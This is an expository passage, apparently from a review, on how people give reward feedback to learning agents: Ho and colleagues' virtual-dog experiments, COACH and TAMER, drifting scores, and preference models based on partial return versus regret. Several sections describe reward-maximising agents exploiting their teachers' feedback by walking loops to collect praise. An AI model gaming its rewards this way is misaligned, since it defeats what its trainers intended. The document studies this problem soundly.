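The experimenters added up each person's feedback along a six-step loop that follows the path and returns to the start through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, with a mean of +1.20. These people were not especially generous, since their feedback averaged -0.03 over all moves, according to the 2019 analysis of the same data.

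A cluster analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers, found two groups of 17 people and a mixed group of 5. One of the larger groups rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the comment hypothesis predicts. The other rewarded any step onto a path tile, even when the dog was walking away from the house. A reward maximiser could exploit this feedback by walking back and forth along the path. Only one person, in the mixed group, gave the kind of feedback that suits a reward maximiser. The 2019 paper used a different measure of similarity and found groups of 15, 16 and 8, so the division into two main types is fairly stable, although some people's group depends on the measure.

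The second large group is a problem for both hypotheses. If steps in both directions along the path earn the same praise, a learner that infers a target policy cannot tell which direction is correct. Misunderstanding explains only some of these cases, since 12 of the 17 people had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or expected the dog to recognise types of tile. Either way, they seem to have been commenting on where the dog was, which differs from the message in the Bayesian model.

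### One dog over many days

Feedback on isolated moves might overstate the problem, because a teacher could begin with generous praise and withdraw it as the dog improves. So in the second experiment, 37 people taught one dog over eight game days. The dog followed a fixed script. It improved over the first five days, walked perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the six-step loop on day eight. Participants did not notice that their feedback had no effect, and all rated the dog at least somewhat responsive.

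On the last day, 24 of the 37 teachers gave net positive feedback around the loop, with a mean of +0.67. Rewards for correct steps had shrunk over the week, which Ho and colleagues describe as some teachers trying to wean the dog off rewards. But the three correct steps before the house still earned about 0.65 each that day.

The 2019 paper extended the period of perfect behaviour to seven days, with 41 new teachers. When the dog then walked the loop, the average total was only +0.19, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.15). The correct steps before the house still earned about 0.43. Ho and colleagues note that other loops may have remained, and that a teacher who wanted to remove the incentive could easily have made the total negative. Both points are fair, but the result weakens the claim that positive circuits persist through successful training. The decline would also make sense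 if people judged the dog by what they had come to expect of it. Experiments on dogs with different past behaviour address this possibility directly.

### Do teachers adapt to a learner that exploits them?

In the third set of experiments, people taught programs that learned from their feedback and so, unlike a scripted dog, could exploit their teacher. The set consisted of three experiments with 180 people each. Each participant taught one of six learners over ten game days of up to ten steps each.

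Two of the six learners inferred the target policy, using the two priors described above. The other four maximised reward. Two of these were model-free and learned the value of actions by trial and error. The other two were model-based. They had the layout of the grid and could plan a new route as soon as the feedback changed. One learner of each type started with neutral expectations, and the other with optimistic ones that encouraged it to explore.

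Before recruiting anyone, the experimenters used simulated teachers to check that all six learners could succeed in the time available. One simulated teacher gave a large reward at the house and punished moves into the garden or backwards along the path, and all six learners eventually learned the route from it. Another rewarded every correct move and punished all others, which worked mainly for the two learners that inferred the target policy. Human teachers could therefore have used a strategy that would have worked for any of the six learners.

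In the first of the three experiments, the learner made a random move one time in five. Teachers got all six learners to stay on the path, but only the two inferring learners reliably went into the house. The reward maximisers kept collecting praise along the way. Removing the random moves, which made it easier to see what the dog had learned, did not change this. Model-based reward maximisers did worse overall than model-free ones in all three experiments because, as in Knox and Stone's maze with the pit, the better planners were better at finding the loops.

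Teachers hardly adapted to the type of learner. If they had understood that the learner was collecting their rewards, they could have stopped rewarding the steps before the house. In the first experiment, they gave about the same rewards for these steps whether the learner maximised reward or inferred the policy (p = 0.86), and they gave model-based maximisers slightly more than model-free ones. In the second, rewards again did not differ overall (p = 0.36), although teachers gave reward maximisers somewhat larger rewards for correct steps close to the house. In the third, there was no detectable difference between learners.

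Most trainers of far-sighted agents in Knox and Stone's maze gave more punishment than reward. This is compatible with Ho and colleagues' result, even though it looks like adaptation. An agent that goes round in loops makes more wrong moves, so a trainer who applies the same standard to every move will punish it more often. Ho and colleagues compared rewards for the same correct moves across learners, which is a cleaner test of whether the standard itself changed.

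### Other explanations for the loops

If teachers assumed that dogs cannot plan beyond the next reward, the loops would not be evidence that people use rewards to communicate. Ho and colleagues checked this by asking the participants in the first experiment what a dog would prefer. Of the 39, 35 thought that it would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. The experimenters then counted the loops again, including one through the garden only if the participant's own answers implied that the dog would gain from it. They found that 36 of the 39 had created at least one positive circuit, a count that does not depend on an assumed discount factor. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward-maximising policy contained a loop for 38 of the 39, and results were similar at several other values.

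The check is incomplete because a person may believe that a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises, yet doubt that it would plan a six-step detour to get them. The live experiments partly address this, since teachers there could watch the learner go back for more. A dog also doesn't need a long horizon to collect extra praise. If a teacher praises every step on the path, a dog that plans six steps ahead can already gain by walking back and forth once before it enters the house.

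The response scale could also explain the positive circuits, because its slider mixed typical incentives (shocks and biscuits) with typical comments (scolding and praise). To test this, another 80 people did the first experiment with either purely physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) or purely verbal feedback. Positive circuits appeared for 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group. The two ends of the scale also seem to balance. When asked whether a dog would choose one shock and one biscuit over nothing, 16 participants thought it would, 16 thought it would not, and 7 thought it would not care.

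To test whether the cover story affected the results, the last live experiment replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to walk to the bathroom along a wooden floor without stepping on a white carpet. Teachers again succeeded with the inferring learners and mostly failed with the reward maximisers. However, all participants knew they were teaching a cartoon, and no version described the learner as a robot or a computer program, the case that matters most for training artificial agents.

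A harder objection is that people may intend their rewards as incentives but be bad at designing them. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) explain in *Social is special* that the design is difficult because the teacher has to punish every move that leads back to a rewarded step, and the number of such moves grows with the task. The 2019 paper itself mentions that people who understand reinforcement learning commonly make this mistake. Teachers who keep rewarding a dog that loops back may have noticed the problem without knowing how to solve it.

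The experiments cannot fully settle whether people meant their rewards as comments or meant them to be collected and designed them poorly. They show more clearly that the feedback taught a learner that treated it as comments and misled one that added it up. For someone choosing a learning algorithm, this matters more than the teachers' intentions. There may also be no sharp line between the two uses. Ho and colleagues point out that if rewards were arbitrary signs, a shock could just as well mean "correct", but hardly anyone would use it that way.

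### Rewards for what the agent should do next

Both of Ho and colleagues' models assume that a signal refers to the move just made, and their software enforced this by waiting for an answer after every move. When people can give feedback at any time, some use it to refer to future moves. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a character in a virtual kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie was a standard reward maximiser with $\gamma = 0.75$. Trainers sent positive or negative messages with the mouse, and could click on an object to show that a message was about it. The instructions described these messages as feedback.

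Eight of the 18 trainers gave fewer than half of their messages about objects to the object Sophie had last used. The clearest case is praise for an empty bowl or baking tray on the shelf while Sophie stood facing it, which 15 people gave at least once. Neither object had been useful yet, so the praise could only mean "use this next". The learning algorithm credited it to whatever Sophie had just done. An algorithm that treats such praise as a reward for the last action, or as a judgement of that action, will learn something the trainer did not intend.

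These trainers did change their behaviour when they saw how Sophie responded. Many stopped sending messages about objects because these "did not seem to be working". They also gave more feedback per action as training went on, although the researchers had expected less, and said in interviews that they had realised it was helping. All but one eventually taught Sophie the task. Trainers can evidently discover that a type of message has no effect, but it is harder for them to notice that praise has the wrong effect several moves later, as in the dog experiments. The MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page recommends that the agent show what it is about to do, for example by looking at an object before picking it up, so that trainers understand it more accurately.

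### How people interpret praise and punishment

Ho and colleagues argued in 2017 that people learn more from feedback when they treat it as information about the value of an action. In their example, a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to earn praise, she should stop when he leaves the room, but if she takes the praise as evidence that sharing leads to something good, his absence gives her no reason to stop. Learners who treat feedback this way can also draw conclusions about actions that the teacher never mentioned. For example, a toddler whose mother scolds him for climbing onto a chair next to the kitchen counter may infer that the shiny object on the counter is off limits too.

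In this account, a signal is close to an action value, whereas the 2019 model treats it only as a label. The 2017 argument is mainly theoretical. Its evidence about children comes largely from studies of imitation, and little of it concerns how children respond to reward and punishment.

Later experiments tested the idea on punishment between people. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations prefer it. They also expect a punishment to teach more when its message is easier to infer. These findings would make no sense if punishment worked only by harming the person punished. Ho and colleagues cite related work in which people who had punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed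 that they had understood the message.

What people learn from a punishment also depends on what they already believe. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, measured what observers conclude when an authority punishes someone in an imaginary society. According to MIT's *Learning from punishment*, an account of the study, participants judged how wrong the act was and how just, selfish or biased the authority was, both before and after they saw the punishment. Depending on their earlier beliefs, some took the punishment as evidence that the act was wrong, and others as evidence that the authority was unfair. A Bayesian model in which observers reason about the authority's motives reproduced these differences. A reward function leaves out such reasoning because it assigns a punishment the same number whatever the learner believes about the person who gave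 it.

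## Does feedback on an action depend on how the agent behaved before?

How a learner interprets praise depends on its beliefs about the teacher, and the praise itself may depend on what the teacher has come to expect of the learner. This second dependence would be a problem for any algorithm that treats feedback as reward. A reward function gives each action in each state one fixed number, as do action values under the best policy and right-or-wrong labels. If a trainer praises a step in the first minute and criticises the same step from the same state in the tenth, no such function fits both signals. A program that fits such a function anyway learns something close to the average of the two signals. Zhang and colleagues call models with fixed numbers "policy-independent" and models in which feedback also varies with the agent's current behaviour "policy-dependent".

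A designer could keep the reward function fixed by including the agent's recent behaviour in the state. But an agent with a long horizon might then gain more reward by behaving badly at first, so that the trainer praises a mediocre action as an improvement. Whether it gains depends on how harshly the trainer punishes the bad behaviour.

### The same step from three dogs

MacGlashan and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green cells. The dog followed a script for three episodes. In the first two, one group saw bad behaviour, with the dog walking straight through the green cells. Another saw passable behaviour, with the dog avoiding the green cells but taking a longer route than necessary. A third saw good behaviour, with the dog taking the shortest permitted route. In the last episode, all three groups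 saw the passable route. Participants rated every step on a slider from -50 to 50, with "do nothing" at zero. The experimenters compared the groups' ratings of the first step of the last episode, which was the same action from the same cell in all three groups.

| First two episodes | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Passable | -18.3 | -23.5 | 24.6 |
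| Good | -10.8 | -18 | 20.7 |

Feedback was significantly above zero in the group that had seen a bad dog (p < 0.05) and significantly below zero in the groups that had seen a passable dog (p < 0.01) or a good one (p < 0.05). The bad-dog group differed significantly from each of the other two (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other.

Earlier studies found that trainers give less praise as training goes on, as Ho and colleagues' teachers did over a week with one dog, but fatigue could also explain that decline. It cannot explain the result from the three groups here, because all of them had watched two episodes before they judged the step.

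Individual answers varied widely. The 28-point gap between the first two groups is only slightly larger than the standard deviation within each. For the bad dog, the mean is far below the median, so some participants punished the step heavily even though the dog had improved. Participants also had more information than trainers usually do, because they read in the instructions whether earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" and saw an example of each.

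The experiment is better evidence that past behaviour affects feedback than that feedback equals the advantage over the current policy. If a dog always takes the passable route, its next step along that route has an advantage of zero, yet participants gave that step -18.3 on average. The advantage would also be lowest when the dog had previously behaved well, but the mean feedback differs slightly in the opposite direction. People may have compared the step both with what the dog used to do and with the best route.

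People may even judge one agent against a different one. In the robot study by Eggers and colleagues, participants rated the first robot they saw 3.86 on average and the second 3.35. The researchers suspect that participants used the first as a baseline for the second. The evidence is weak, because the study had only 14 participants and a gripper broke on the second day.

### How the advantage changes as the agent learns

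MacGlashan and colleagues modelled feedback as the advantage partly because it reproduces three strategies that behaviour analysts teach trainers: praising a good action less as it becomes routine, scaling feedback to the size of the improvement or lapse, and praising a flawed action while it is progress but punishing it later.

The preprint of MacGlashan and colleagues illustrates this with a state that offers three actions, for an agent that already behaves perfectly everywhere else. Suppose the actions have values of 2, 6 and 10. If the agent almost always takes the same action, the value of the state is nearly equal to that action's value, and subtracting it gives the advantages:

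| The agent's usual action | Feedback on the worst action | Feedback on the middle action | Feedback on the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | +4 | +8 |
| Middle | -4 | 0 | +4 |
| Best | -8 | -4 | 0 |

An agent's trainer praises the middle action at first, but criticises it once the agent has learned the best one. Praise for the best action shrinks gradually as the agent chooses it more often. If the agent takes the best action with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the worst, the state is worth $2 + 8p$, so the best action receives feedback of $8(1-p)$. This is 4 when $p = 0.5$ and 0.8 when $p = 0.9$.

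Trainers seem to praise an agent less as it improves, but they still reward actions that are no better than its usual ones. Ho and colleagues' teachers kept rewarding correct steps after a week of perfect behaviour, when the advantage would have been zero. Almost all of Knox and Stone's Tetris and mountain-car trainers gave more reward than punishment, whereas the advantage averages zero over an agent's own choices.

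### COACH puts the trainer in place of the critic

Many reinforcement learning programs have an actor, which holds the policy, and a critic, which estimates values. After each step, the critic computes how much better the step went than expected:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

If the value estimates are correct, $\delta$ averages out to the advantage of the action. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) drops the critic and uses the trainer's feedback $f$ instead of $\delta$. The policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(s,a)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each signal, COACH makes the change

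$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)$ makes the action more likely. COACH divides the gradient by the action's probability because the agent takes common actions more often and would otherwise adjust them too much. The feedback determines whether the action becomes more or less likely, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the change.

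Suppose the agent has two actions, each with a preference score that the softmax formula turns into a probability, and $\alpha = 0.5$. Praise of 1 raises the probability of an action from 20% to 36%, but raises that of an action already at 95% to only 95.2%. A signal of 0 changes nothing, so the trainer can stop praising a habit without weakening it.

The proof of convergence relies on a standard theorem about how the expected return changes with the policy:

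$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $\rho$ is the expected return and $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the agent visits state $s$, with later visits discounted. If the feedback is $Q^\pi(s,a)$, each COACH update is on average a step in this direction, and the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve. The result still holds if the trainer subtracts any amount $v(s)$ that is the same for every action in a state. The action probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero and the subtracted amount cancels out. Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ gives the advantage.

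This cancellation makes COACH less dependent on the exact advantage than its motivation suggests. A trainer who judges the agent against an outdated picture of its behaviour, or who overrates every action in a state by the same amount, still pushes the policy in the right direction on average. If the agent instead adds up its feedback in an episodic task, the same overrating can create a positive circuit. Even with COACH, the differences in feedback between actions still have to match the differences in their long-run value under the agent's current policy, and trainers can only estimate that policy by watching the agent.

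### Trials with a robot and in Minecraft

For live use, COACH has to deal with delayed and infrequent signals. It assigns each signal to a step a fixed time earlier and keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of recent choices that fades by a factor $\lambda$ per step:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

Feedback then changes the parameters in the direction of the whole trace, so one press can affect a sequence of actions. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer had buttons worth +1, -1 and +4. For the +1 and -1 buttons, $\lambda$ was 0.95, so an action one second earlier received about 21% as much credit as the latest one. For the +4 button, $\lambda$ was 0.9999, so an action one minute earlier received about 83% as much.

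The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. Three were simple, such as following a ball. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach and turn away from a ball, then a cylinder, and the robot combined these lessons by moving back and forth between the two objects. For the fifth, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder, then pressed +4 to reinforce the whole approach. TAMER learned only the three simple behaviours and tended to forget earlier lessons.

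MacGlashan and colleagues traced the forgetting to the way TAMER handles a small reward. They used many rapid reward presses to teach a robot running TAMER to stay still when it saw the ball, and then to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove off after the trainer rewarded this with a single press. TAMER had predicted a much larger reward for staying, so the single press lowered its prediction below the value of driving forward. A trainer who praises less as the agent improves can cause this error without noticing, whereas in COACH any positive signal strengthens the action.

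These trials show that COACH can work on a real robot, but they are a poor test of how well it would work for ordinary people. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used the strategies COACH supports.

*Deep COACH* extends COACH to a neural network whose only input is the screen image. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, two of the researchers used it to train an agent in the video game Minecraft, with fewer than 100 feedback signals and 10 to 15 minutes per task. The agent learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. The original COACH, with a simpler policy, did not reliably learn either task. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but needed many signals before its behaviour changed. On the patrol task it often stopped, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered.

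To get more out of each signal, Deep COACH stores records of up to ten steps of behaviour with the feedback that followed, and learns from them repeatedly. It corrects for changes in how likely the policy is to choose the stored actions, but not for changes in what the feedback would be, since the trainer was responding to the agent's policy at the time. If a trainer once praised a flawed step because it was an improvement, the stored praise keeps reinforcing that step after the agent has found a better one. Reusing old feedback therefore conflicts with the assumption that feedback depends on the current policy, although the conflict may matter little in a 15-minute session.

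### Which algorithm fails with which feedback

Because developers can't know in advance how a trainer will give feedback, MacGlashan and colleagues also ran simulations in which the feedback was not the kind the algorithm was designed for. An agent had to cross an 8-by-5 grid while avoiding a row of bad cells. One simulated trainer gave only the task's rewards, +5 at the goal and -1 in a bad cell. Another also gave +1 for every correct action, and a third gave the exact advantage of each action over the current policy. The researchers ran each combination of trainer and algorithm 99 times.

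Q-learning, which adds up future feedback, did well with the task's rewards but fell into positive circuits when every correct action earned +1. With advantages as feedback, it learned slowly, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes. TAMER did best with feedback on correct actions. With advantages, 29% of its runs never improved, but that figure may not apply to TAMER as normally used, because the simulated version added each new signal to its prediction instead of moving the prediction towards the signal. COACH did well with both correct-action feedback and advantages. It did poorly with the task's rewards until it had a long trace ($\lambda = 0.9$), so that the reward at the goal also reinforced earlier actions.

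Shah and colleagues looked for a version that handles all three kinds of feedback. They showed that the original COACH ignores the discount factor and behaves as if $\gamma = 1$, which can lead to the wrong policy when the feedback consists of rewards or labels. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies feedback at step $k$ of an episode by $\gamma^k$ and uses a trace that never fades. If $g_t$ is the term that step $t$ adds to the trace, the parameters change over an episode by

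$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_{t} g_t \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^k f_k$$

Each action therefore gets credit for all the discounted feedback that follows it. If the feedback is reward, the inner sum is on average the action value, multiplied by $\gamma^t$, and E-COACH follows the standard gradient. If the feedback is the advantage, every later term averages zero because the agent is then following its usual policy. Only the advantage of the action remains on average, but the later terms still add noise, which can slow learning.

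When the feedback consists of labels, the proof assumes that they never stop. In the corridor, E-COACH would have the same incentive to loop as any other agent that adds up praise. The fading factor $\lambda$ acts as a kind of horizon. Without a trace, COACH cannot fall into a positive circuit by collecting later praise, but it also cannot learn from a reward that arrives several steps after the action that earned it.

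The table combines the results of the two papers.

| Algorithm | One-step reward | Right-or-wrong label | Advantage over current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Works | Loops in one simulation, works in the other | Unreliable in one simulation, works in the other |
| TAMER | Does badly | Works | Has difficulty, and some runs never improve |
| COACH without a trace | Does badly | Works | Works |
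| E-COACH | Converges | Converges if the labels never stop | Converges |

Neither paper has a proof for Q-learning when the feedback is an advantage, and their simulations give conflicting results. The rewards change whenever the agent's policy does, and the policy changes in response to the rewards, so the two have to stabilise together. Simulated trainers never misjudge the agent's policy or get tired, so these results show only what happens when feedback follows one model exactly.

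### Drift in live scores

*Pref-GUIDE* looked for changes in feedback in a much larger set of human data. Fifty people had given live scores while watching agents learn to bowl (five minutes), find treasure or play hide and seek (ten minutes each). An image-recognition network turned short clips of the agent's behaviour into lists of numbers, and a projection placed similar clips close together on a map. Most evaluators gave neighbouring clips very different scores, though this was less clear in bowling. For one evaluator, the researchers also picked out pairs of nearly identical clips at least 100 time steps apart and again found very different scores.

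They suggest that people's standards shift during training. An evaluator may praise an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the goal. If $q$ is the quality of a clip, $b$ the evaluator's current standard and $\varepsilon$ random error, this idea amounts to

$$f = q - b + \varepsilon$$

If a program predicts $f$ from the clip alone, changes in $b$ look like differences in quality. *Pref-GUIDE* therefore compares only clips from the same five-second window, during which $b$ hardly changes, so $b$ cancels out. Each window contains ten clips, which give 45 pairs. *Pref-GUIDE* counts scores that differ by less than 5% of the scale as a tie, and fits a reward model to the resulting preferences.

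With data from the 15 evaluators who did best on cognitive tests, this method trained better agents in all three games than direct prediction of the scores did. With data from all 50 evaluators, it did slightly worse than direct prediction in the treasure game. A version in which the 50 evaluators' reward models voted on each pair did best overall and beat expert-written rewards in two games.

The maps and paired clips do not show why the scores changed. Random error could produce both, since a careless evaluator will give different scores to similar clips. A fair check would be whether scores differ more between similar clips minutes apart than between those seconds apart. The clips are also only three images long, so an agent entering an empty corner for the first time looks the same as one returning to a corner it has already searched. An evaluator who remembers the difference could apply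 a constant standard and still score the two clips differently.

One result does point to more than random error. When the researchers compared clips from the whole session instead of from five-second windows, the agents did worse. Slow drift in the scores would cause this, but the drift could come from fatigue as well as from rising expectations. To separate the two, an experimenter could bring back an early, less competent version of the agent late in the session. If trainers judge relative to recent behaviour, their scores for the same mediocre steps should rise again as the agent recovers, whereas tired trainers would have no reason to raise them.

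The closest experiment measured how often people give feedback, not whether it is positive. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had students train TAMER to play Tetris. In one group, the agent deliberately chose worse moves whenever its trainer's feedback became less frequent. Across all participants, this made no significant difference to how often they gave feedback. Among trainers whose agents learned to play well, those with misbehaving agents gave more feedback than those whose agents always made their best move, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), with 10 and 16 people in the two groups. If this difference is real, some of the decline in feedback during training reflects satisfaction with the agent and is reversible.

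In another experiment, Knox and colleagues told 27 people that they were teaching the agent and 30 that they were critiquing a recording of it. Both groups gave feedback about equally often, and their feedback produced equally good agents. This fits the view that trainers mainly comment on what they see, since the second group saw no learner to motivate. The experiment with scripted dogs remains the strongest evidence on whether feedback depends on past behaviour, because only that experiment varied the agent's history while keeping the judged step and the length of training the same.

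## What do people compare when they choose between two segments?

Drifting standards matter less when people choose between two segments than when they give live scores, because they judge both segments at the same time. But we cannot tell from the choice alone what they compared. They may have added up the good and bad things that happened in each segment, as most algorithms assume, or judged how well the agent acted in its situation. In a 2022 experiment with a small delivery game, the second explanation fitted people's choices somewhat better than the first, and a mixture of the two fitted best.

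### Fitting rewards to choices

The standard method became popular through Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who described it in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They put the cost of 5,000 comparisons at about five hours of human work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Their formula gives each segment $\sigma$ a score, its partial return $R(\sigma)$, which is the sum of the rewards inside the segment. The difference between the two scores determines how likely the person is to choose the first segment:

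$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2))}}$$

If two segments have equal scores, the predicted probability of a person choosing either one is 50%. A lead of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scoring segment to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The same S-shaped curve appears in the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons from 1952, and economists and psychologists use it to model choices in general. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

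Nobody knows the rewards in advance, so a program looks for the ones that make the person's answers most probable. It does this by minimising a loss over all the pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \bigl[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\bigr]$$

If the person chose the first segment, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. If they chose the second, the values are reversed, and for a tie both are 0.5. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the formula gave the chosen segment a probability of 88%, and 2.13 if it gave 12%. Once the program has found the rewards with the lowest loss, a reinforcement learner maximises their sum over whole episodes.

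The loss works with any formula for $P$, so the assumption about what people compare is entirely in the score. In the corridor from the first section, where every step has a reward of -1, two steps towards the goal and two steps away both have a partial return of -2. The formula therefore predicts that people will choose each equally often, which is hard to believe. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point out in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that the reward functions fitted in the 2017 work reflected rewards that were still to come, which suggests that people were considering what would happen after the clip ended.

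### Regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret, the amount by which the agent's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \bigl[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\bigr].$$

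The first term is the best return available when the segment begins. The bracket contains the return the agent collected plus the best it can still achieve, so the difference is the return it lost. For two steps away from the goal, starting three steps from it, regret is -3 - (-2 - 5) = 4. For two steps towards the goal, it is -3 - (-2 - 1) = 0. Replacing partial return with negated regret in the choice formula now gives the walk towards the goal a 98% chance of being preferred.

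Knox and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the segment ends. The other starts in a position where a crash is likely and gets away with only a scrape. Suppose the reward is −100 for a crash and −5 for a scrape, and the scrape was the best possible outcome for the second car.

| | Car speeding towards the wall | Car escaping with a scrape |
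|---|---|---|
| Best return possible at the start | 0 | -5 |
| Partial return | 0 | -5 |
| Best return still possible at the end | -100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

Under the partial-return formula, people would almost always choose the first car, because nothing bad has happened to it yet, but under the regret formula they would almost always choose the second.

When chance plays a part, the formula above mixes good decisions with good luck. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 one time in a thousand, so that buying one loses 0.9 on average. An agent that buys a winning ticket has a partial return of 99 and a $\text{regret}_d$ of -99, so both formulas rank it far above an agent that kept its money. Knox and colleagues therefore define regret in general by the action value, which averages over luck:

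$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \bigl[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

The regret of buying the ticket is now 0.9 whether it wins or loses, and the regret of keeping the money is 0. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by the decision or by the outcome, depending on their training and the interface. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats the outcome-based version as a separate model, called change in expected return.

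Partial return and regret make the same prediction when two segments begin in the same state, both run to the end of the task, and neither involves chance, because the starting values cancel and the final values are zero. Comparing whole episodes therefore makes the choice of formula less important. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the usual formula over returns but ask for preferences between full trajectories to reduce errors from a wrong preference model.

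### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested both formulas on Mechanical Turk workers, using a task in which a delivery van moves one cell at a time around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination gives a reward of +50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and either one ends the episode. Each step gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. A roadblock adds another −1, while a coin adds +1, which at best cancels the penalty for the road. Bad driving is easy to spot on this grid, but the best route from most cells is hard to work out. The researchers chose this combination because many real tasks have both properties.

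Calculating regret requires knowing what reward function people have in mind, so the researchers taught them one. The instructions gave every reward in US dollars, and the goal was to maximise the van's financial result. People drove the van on practice maps, each teaching one or two rules, and then drove two episodes on the real map. Afterwards they judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments, choosing "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The analysis left out the "can't tell" answers.

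The study excluded 58 of its 143 participants for doing too badly on a test of the rules, and another 35 for preferring, at least once, hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Excluding almost two thirds of a sample is unusual, but it probably did little to favour regret, because both formulas predict that people will avoid the sheep. However, the results describe only people who understood the task well.

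The most direct way to test whether state values matter is to hold the difference in partial return constant. Negated regret is the partial return plus the change in state value, $V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$. If people compared only partial returns, this change should have no effect among pairs with the same difference in partial return. Two groups of such pairs were large and varied enough to check. The first segment's partial return was lower by 1 in one group and by 2 in the other. In both groups, people tended to choose the segment with the better change in state value (rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001).

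The researchers then measured how well each formula predicted choices it had not been fitted to. Each formula had one adjustable number, which set the scale of the rewards.

| Formula | Average loss per choice |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Mixture with fitted weights | 0.55 |

These losses mean that regret typically gave a probability of about 56% to the answer a person chose, and partial return about 54%. This gap is modest, and it might be smaller for pairs picked at random, because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two formulas disagree. But none of the formulas could have come close to a loss of zero, because every answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under all of them.

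The mixture uses the three terms of the regret formula but fits their weights to the data. With the weight of the partial return set to 1, the fitted weights are 0.94 for the final state's value and -0.53 for the starting state's value. These two weights would be 1 and -1 under the regret model, and both would be 0 under the partial return model. People thus gave the value of the van's final state almost as much weight as the rewards within the segment, but gave the value of its starting state only about half the weight that regret requires. Adding a fixed rate of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, did not improve any of the predictions.

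### The policies learned from these choices

A formula that predicts choices better should also help a program learn better rewards. Regret is harder to use for this, because $V^*$ depends on the rewards that the program is still learning. To avoid solving the task again after every adjustment to the rewards, Knox and colleagues generated random reward functions, worked out the best policy for each, and recorded how much road, brick and so on the policy would encounter from each cell. The value of any of these policies under new rewards is then a weighted sum of these amounts, and the highest value among them serves as an estimate of $V^*$. They removed policies that were best for the real rewards, so that the program could not start with the answer.

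They split the 1,812 preferences into training sets of different sizes. With about 180 or more preferences, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret formula nearly always did slightly better. With about 18 to 90 preferences, regret led to near-optimal driving more often. The difference in average return was significant at every size tested except the smallest (p = 0.076).

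The researchers collected the preferences in two stages. With only the 1,437 preferences from the first stage, regret scored 0.999 and partial return scored -12.7, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best driving scores 1. This more dramatic result is weak evidence of how people judge, because the two segments in each first-stage pair always had the same number of moves that did not end the episode. Fitting the partial-return formula to such pairs cannot reveal whether an extra move costs or earns money, an identifiability problem. The researchers collected the second set of pairs specifically to help the partial-return formula.

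### What the ranking depends on

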